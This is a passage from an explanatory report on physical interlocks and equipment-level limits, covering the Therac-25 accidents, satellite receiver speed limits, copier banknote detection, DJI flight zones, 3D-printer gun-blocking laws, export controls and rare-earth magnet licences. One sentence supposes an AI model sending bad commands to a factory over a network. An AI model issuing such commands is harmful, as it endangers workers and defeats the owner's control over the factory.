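where m is its mass, r is the distance of its centre of mass from the axis and ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. With a 100-gram bolt 1 centimetre off centre, the force is 99 newtons at 3,000 revolutions a minute and 119 newtons at 3,300. If the spring can resist up to 119 newtons, the bolt stays in place at normal speed and moves outward when the turbine is 10 per cent too fast. As it moves, r increases, so the force grows and the bolt snaps out. It hits a lever that releases the steam valve, and the valve slams shut.

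Without using electricity, the bolt compares the turbine's speed with a limit. It protects the turbine from excess speed whatever the cause, even one that nobody thought of, but not from damage by other means.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a 1980s radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, which absorbed most of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on without the target in position, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

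Earlier models had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer removed some of these from the Therac-25 and relied on software running on a PDP-11, a minicomputer from the company that had made the PDP-14 factory controller. Six patients are known to have received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some around 100 times a normal dose, and at least three died as a result.

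One of the faults involved a one-byte counter. While an operator was setting up a treatment, the program repeatedly added 1 to the counter and checked the turntable's position only if the result was not zero. A byte can hold only 256 different values, so on every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that instant, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

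Another fault appeared when an operator corrected the treatment settings very quickly. The older Therac-20 had the same software fault. It blew fuses and caused puzzling breakdowns, but it didn't injure anyone because the hardware interlocks blocked the beam.

Nancy Leveson, who later wrote the textbook on safe design that Tegmark and Omohundro recommend, published the best-known investigation with Clark Turner in 1993. They report that the manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure. The analysis apparently left out software errors. This is the problem Dickson describes, in which a precise number is based on a model with an important part missing. After the accidents, the manufacturer corrected the software and added hardware protection, including an independent circuit that could shut off the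 beam after a single pulse.

A position switch on the turntable, wired to keep the strong beam off unless the target was in place, could have stopped the overdoses even with both faults still in the program. A more powerful computer wouldn't have prevented them.

### Rules that a relay can enforce

A relay or a spring can enforce a rule if the danger depends on a few things a simple sensor can measure and the limits stay the same from one job to the next. Rules about who gave a command need cryptography, and rules about the purpose or consequences of an action need information that no sensor in the machine can supply.

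| Rule | What the check depends on | Simplest way to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| No stroke while the guard is open | Position of the guard | Switch |
| Turbine stays below 3,300 revolutions a minute | Speed | Spring and bolt |
| Both of the operator's hands are on the buttons | Two signals, less than half a second apart | Relays with a timer |
| No strong beam unless the target is in place | Position of the turntable and strength of the beam | Switches and relays |
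| At most 200 strokes per approved job | A count and a valid approval | Microcontroller that verifies a signature |
| Drone stays out of a certain area | A trustworthy position and an up-to-date map | Microcontroller with a satellite navigation receiver |
| Synthesiser makes only approved DNA | The sequence and a valid approval | Signature check, with experts to review sequences |
| Machine never contributes to serious harm | What people will do with the product | No known device |

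The first four rules cover many of the ways industrial machines injure people. They also protect well against an AI model that sends bad commands to a factory over a network, because they work without the planner's cooperation and the factory owner usually wants them to work.

Interlocks can't restrict what an owner makes. A press uses much the same force and movements for a harmless bracket as for a weapon part of a similar shape, so an interlock would allow both. To distinguish between them, someone has to look at the drawing, ask what the part is for and decide whether to approve the job. In a small workshop, that person would normally be the owner.

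## How have limits built into equipment, or placed on its other parts, worked in practice?

Factory owners usually want an interlock on a press because it protects their workers. Other limits restrict what people can do with their own equipment, whether they agree or not. Manufacturers have built such limits into navigation receivers, copiers and drones, and in 2026 two American states passed laws meant to add one to 3D printers. Governments have also restricted machine parts other than processors, such as precision tools, sensors and magnets.

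### Navigation receivers

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its own position and speed, which makes it useful for guiding a missile. Civilian receivers therefore often stop working above 1,000 knots (about 515 metres a second) and 60,000 feet (about 18,300 metres). People still call these the CoCom limits, after the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls against the Soviet bloc until 1994. In its simplest form, the rule is

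no position if speed > 515 m/s AND altitude > 18,300 m

To enforce the limits, the receiver makes two comparisons, using the speed and altitude it has already calculated. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres a second and 12,000 metres, below both limits, so hardly any ordinary users reach them.

People who fly weather balloons are the exception. Some manufacturers apply the altitude and speed limits separately, instead of only when both are exceeded, so their receivers stop reporting at 18,300 metres even when moving slowly. A balloon can rise to 30,000 metres, so hobbyists check the datasheet before they buy.

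The rule applies to manufacturers and exporters. A receiver that works beyond the limits may need an export licence, so makers of cheap receivers build the limits in and sell the same product everywhere. Satellite builders can buy unrestricted receivers under licence. Current international guidelines on missile technology set a speed limit of 600 metres a second for receivers designed for airborne use, with no altitude limit.

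Little public evidence shows how much these restrictions have slowed any missile programme. Russia and China have their own navigation satellites and make their own receivers, and missiles flew on gyroscopes and accelerometers long before satellite navigation existed. The limit probably matters most to a small group that wants to build a fast missile around a shop-bought receiver, and it has no effect on a drone flying at 20 metres a second.

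### Copiers and banknotes

Many banknotes carry a group of small rings in a fixed pattern. The firmware, or built-in software, of most modern copiers, scanners and printers detects this pattern and stops or distorts the copy, according to GNET (2024), a research network that studies extremism and technology.

Image software has a related system for detecting banknotes. The governors of the G10 central banks authorised its development in May 2000, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which represents 36 central banks and note printers. Hardware and software companies adopted it voluntarily. Adobe added banknote detection to Photoshop in 2003, and some designers complained when the program would not open their scans.

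Copiers can detect banknotes fairly easily because central banks design both the note and the mark that identifies it. The copier has to find only one known pattern, and nobody has a legitimate reason to put that pattern on ordinary photographs or documents. Most people never notice the limit, and those who do are usually trying to copy banknotes.

Even so, home printing came to account for much of American counterfeiting. According to the US Secret Service, digital equipment produced less than 1 per cent of the counterfeit notes found in the United States in 1995 and nearly 40 per cent in 2002. By 2013, inkjet and laser printers accounted for about 60 per cent of the counterfeit money it recovered, measured by value. These figures don't show that detection failed, because printers became much cheaper and better over the same period, older notes without the rings stayed in circulation, and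 nobody knows how many people gave up when their copier blocked the copy. The system was never much of an obstacle to professional counterfeiters with printing presses, and CBCDG describes it as one layer of protection among several.

### DJI's flight zones

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones, introduced flight zones in 2013, though no law required it. Fortune (2015) reported that the drone compared its satellite position with a stored map and would not enter restricted airspace. Checking 10,000 circular zones once a second takes about 20,000 multiplications, which even an 8-bit chip could do.

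The system prevented drones from flying in Restricted Zones, such as those around major airports. Pilots could unlock the drone themselves in Authorization Zones. In the two kinds of warning zone, the app displayed a message and the pilot decided whether to fly.

Wallace and colleagues compared these levels by recording 258 DJI flights over 19 days in Tampa, Florida. They recorded no flights in Restricted Zones and only two in Authorization Zones, but 129 in Enhanced Warning Zones, where pilots saw a message and flew anyway. The researchers concluded that the zones worked only if they restricted the flight in some way.

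The comparison is suggestive, but it lacks a baseline. If Restricted Zones covered 1 per cent of the area and pilots chose places at random, there would still be a 7 per cent chance of seeing none of the 258 flights there. Many pilots would also avoid a runway without DJI's restrictions. The detector picked up only DJI drones, so the study can't show what people with other makes or home-built drones would have done.

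The zones also did not make pilots follow the official rules. Researchers working for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tracked drones near three American airports while the restrictions were still in force. At Terre Haute, Indiana, they could match only 121 of 376 flights to an automated FAA approval, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025). Some of the other flights may have had another kind of permission.

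DJI replaced its American no-fly zones with warnings on 13 January 2025 (DJI, 2025), after making similar changes in Britain and parts of Europe the year before. Before the change, pilots could get FAA approval to fly near an airport almost instantly, but then had to apply to DJI and wait for someone to review the request. Authorised pilots, including emergency responders, sometimes waited hours or days for an unlock code, according to DroneDJ (2025). DJI's map also followed an international airport standard that didn't always match the FAA's boundaries. In November 2025 the company began extending the change worldwide, according to DroneXL's *DJI Gives Pilots Full Airspace Control. The World Holds Its Breath* (2025).

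DJI defended the decision by pointing out that regulators had never required the zones and had chosen other tools, such as a radio signal that works like a number plate. It also reported no evidence of increased risk in Europe. ASSURE predicted more flights into protected airspace, but its data ended before the American change. Because DJI is an interested party and ASSURE was making a prediction, neither source establishes whether the change increased risk.

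### 3D printers and gun parts

3D printers build objects in layers from digital designs, and some people use them to make guns without serial numbers. In 2026, three states considered rules that would require the printers themselves to block the printing of guns.

| State | Rule | Status | When the printer rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Printers sold in the state must block firearm parts | Law since May 2026 | 2029 at the earliest, and only if experts find it feasible |
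| California (AB 2047) | Sellers can't sell a printer without blocking technology that meets an industry standard | Law since September 2026 | After the standards body ASTM International publishes a standard |
| Washington (HB 2321) | Printers sold in the state must block firearm parts | Died in March 2026 | Never |
| Washington (HB 2320) | Unlicensed people may not use printers or milling machines to make guns, and limits apply to sharing design files | Law since March 2026 | No printer rule |

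The New York law (Public.Law, *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*) also covers machines that cut objects out of solid material. A working group has a year to recommend standards, and the state then has nine months to write the rules. If the group decides that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to write rules until the group decides otherwise.

California's law has a similar escape clause. Starting no later than July 2027, the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard, according to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026). If it finds one, it has up to two years to issue guidance. If none exists by July 2029, it can stop checking. Printers that people already own are exempt (Udinmwen, 2026, *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*).

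Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that ASTM will never publish a standard because reliable detection is impossible. Stevenson writes for a trade site and opposes such laws, and "never" is a strong claim, but the law does depend on a decision that ASTM has no duty to make. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes a much tougher June draft that would have required manufacturers to certify each model and made it a crime to disable the check in order to make guns. The official summary of the final law includes neither provision.

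Washington's legislature considered the two approaches in separate bills, as GeekWire explained when they were introduced. HB 2321, which would have changed the machine, died in committee. The governor signed HB 2320, which restricts what people do with the machine, on 24 March, according to NRA-ILA's *Washington* (2026), a notice from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association.

### The computing that detection needs

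A 3D printer follows a long list of small movements and has no model of the finished object. One simple rectangular part takes 173,490 lines of instructions, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes the laws. A program that checks for gun parts has to rebuild the shape from those movements and compare it with known designs.

A rough calculation shows why the 8-bit boards in many older printers can't do this. A coarse model of the object, with 128 points along each side and one bit per point, takes up 256 kilobytes, but those boards have only about 8 kilobytes of working memory. GNET cites a study that found more than 2,100 different 3D-printed firearm designs, and storing that many coarse models would take about 550 megabytes without compression. An ordinary PC could compare the object with all of them in a few seconds, at least if it turned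 the object only in 90-degree steps, which gives 24 orientations. Newer printers have more memory, and a better program would need less, but a larger computer is still better suited to the task.

The check must therefore run either on a server or in the slicer, the PC program that turns a design into printer instructions. With a server, the printer needs a connection and must send out each file, which exposes private designs. With a slicer, the printer must accept files only from an approved one, which EFF expects to require cryptographic signatures.

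Even an 8-bit board could verify that a file came from an approved program. At 30 characters a line, the rectangular part's instructions come to about 5 megabytes. The shared-key method that Hutter and Schwabe timed at 195 cycles per byte would authenticate them in about a minute on a 16 MHz chip, while the print could take hours. Deciding what the object is takes more computing than verifying the file, but neither requires an AI accelerator.

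### Sponsors and critics

Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored the California bill, argues that existing laws punish people after they make a gun, while blocking the print stops them from making it. It points to teenagers who printed weapons at home. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites data suggesting that the number of 3D-printed guns police recovered at crime scenes in major cities rose by almost 1,000 per cent over five years, though the starting number may have been small. Police reported nearly 27,500 privately made guns from crimes to federal authorities in 2023, up from about 1,600 six years earlier, but the figures don't show how many were 3D-printed, according to Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York could block 3D printers from making guns*.

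Lieb also quotes an employee of Physna, which develops shape-matching software, who called the technique mature and ready for this job. But Adafruit, an electronics company, argues in 3D Printing Industry that no program can reliably identify a gun part from geometry alone, because pipes, brackets and wheelchair parts have similar shapes. Gun designers also have no reason to add a unique identifying mark to their designs, as central banks could do with banknotes.

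When gun parts are rare among print jobs, even software with a low error rate can refuse far more harmless jobs than gun parts. Suppose one job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the software catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of everything else. In a million jobs, it would stop 95 of the 100 gun parts and refuse 9,999 harmless jobs, or about 105 for every gun part it stopped. California's June draft called for limits on both missed gun parts and wrongful refusals, but did not require perfect detection.

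In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security writer Schneier (2026) accepts the aim but compares the proposal to copy protection, which also tries to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing. Critics expect skilled people to get around the check, as does Bill Decker, who heads a 3D-printing association that supports the laws.

Sponsors could fairly answer that many of the people in their examples were teenagers with ordinary printers, and that a limit that stops beginners would still be worth having. Neither state's sales requirement has taken effect, so there are no results to examine yet. Decker estimates that the world already has more than 3 million 3D printers.

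### Tools, converters and sensors

Export-control lists cover far more than chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, sorts dual-use items into nine categories. Computers are one, and others include special materials, materials processing, sensors and lasers, navigation, and aerospace and propulsion. Separate groups of countries maintain lists for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological equipment.

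A few published entries show how the thresholds work:

- **Machine tools** fall under control according to how accurately they position the cutter and how many axes they can move together.
- **Frequency converters**, which set a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its electricity supply, are common in factories. The nuclear list covers only those with a high output frequency and very steady control.
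- **Gyroscopes and accelerometers** fall under control if they are accurate enough for demanding navigation. The ones in a phone are nowhere near that.

These thresholds follow the same logic as Goodman and Wolcott's floor and ceiling for supercomputers, and for some parts there is a gap between the floor and the ceiling. An 8-bit chip can move the cutter of a hobby mill, but the mill's accuracy comes from its screws, bearings and frame. Building a precise machine tool takes long experience, and a faster processor can't make up for a poor frame. A government can therefore restrict some very precise machines without restricting the controllers or affecting most ordinary workshops.

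Participating countries apply the rules to their exporters through national licences. A buyer with an ordinary civilian purpose can usually get the part after some paperwork. Often only a few makers can produce parts above the threshold, and most are in countries that coordinate their controls. China, which does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, is an important exception for machine tools.

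Russia's experience since 2022 gives some idea of what happens when a determined state loses its usual suppliers. Western countries cut off many goods with military uses, but Russia kept fighting and bought more from China. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices Chinese exporters charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87 per cent on average between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for similar goods sold elsewhere. This average covers many kinds of product and doesn't measure how much the loss of any one part reduced arms production. It is also a poor guide to the effect on a small group, which would have less money and fewer friendly suppliers but might need only one machine.

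### China's magnet licences

A permanent magnet lets a motor be small and efficient because it supplies part of the magnetic field without electricity. The strongest common type contains neodymium, iron and boron, and weakens when it gets hot. Adding a little dysprosium or terbium, two of the scarcer rare-earth elements, lets it work at higher temperatures. Cars use these magnets in electric drive motors, power steering and many small motors and sensors.

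China makes about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth magnets. On 4 April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. The rule covered shipments to every country, and applicants had to explain who would use the magnets and for what.

The effect was fast. In May, China exported 1,238 tonnes of rare-earth magnets, 74 per cent less than a year earlier, according to its customs data. Ford stopped production at its Chicago plant for about a week that month, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift small car in Japan. In early June, the European association of car-parts suppliers reported that some production lines had shut down and that China had approved only about a quarter of several hundred licence applications.

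Exports then recovered to 3,188 tonnes in June and more than 6,100 in August, as officials issued more licences and the two governments eased their dispute. The licensing rule remained in force, so the decline came largely from how officials handled applications, and they could reverse it without changing the rule.

As in the Nexperia dispute over basic chips, carmakers suffered because they needed a steady supply of a specific part. They could use motors with no permanent magnets, as some electric cars do, or weaker magnets made from iron oxide, which are cheap and common. But changing a motor's design can affect its size, weight and cooling, and a carmaker has to test the result before selling it.

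Someone building ten small motors would have needed only half a kilogram of magnets if each motor used 50 grams. That is one part in 2.5 million of what China exported in its lowest month. Old motors and hard disks also contain such magnets. The case shows that one dominant supplier can stop large factories within weeks, but it gives no reason to think the same rule would stop a workshop.

### Four differences between the cases

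The table compares the six limits by how many suppliers there are, how easy substitution is, what ordinary users want, and how useful partial coverage is.

| Limit | Suppliers | Ease of substitution | Do ordinary users want it removed? | Is partial coverage useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver speed and altitude | Several chip designers | Hard for a small group, easier for a state | Almost never | Yes, against fast missiles built from shop-bought parts |
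| Banknote detection | A limited number of large copier and software companies | Easy for a professional with a press | Rarely | Yes, against casual copying |
| Drone flight zones | One dominant company | Easy, with another make | Often, especially professionals who already have permission | Yes, against mistakes |
| 3D-printer blocking | Many | Easy, with an existing printer or another kind of machine | Often | Perhaps, against beginners |
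| Precision tools and sensors | Few at the highest accuracy | Hard at the highest accuracy, easy below it | Buyers dislike delays, but many can get a licence | Yes, it raises costs |
| Rare-earth magnets | Most production is in one country | Slow for a mass producer, easy for a small buyer | Yes | Yes as pressure on industry, hardly at all against a workshop |

Having few suppliers makes a limit easy to introduce but doesn't make it last. DJI could add zones to most of the world's consumer drones with a software update and remove them the same way. Whether a limit lasts seems to depend more on how much it gets in users' way. The receiver and banknote limits rarely obstruct ordinary customers, and they have lasted for decades. DJI's zones regularly delayed people who had official permission, and DJI dropped them after about 12 years. Six cases are too few to prove a pattern, and legal duties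 also matter, since export law supports the receiver limit and nothing required DJI to keep its zones.

Partial coverage helps most when harm comes from many small acts. A limit that stops nine out of ten attempts to copy banknotes prevents roughly nine tenths of the loss. The same success rate gives much less protection against a group that needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently has a 10 per cent chance of getting through, a group that tries ten times has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.
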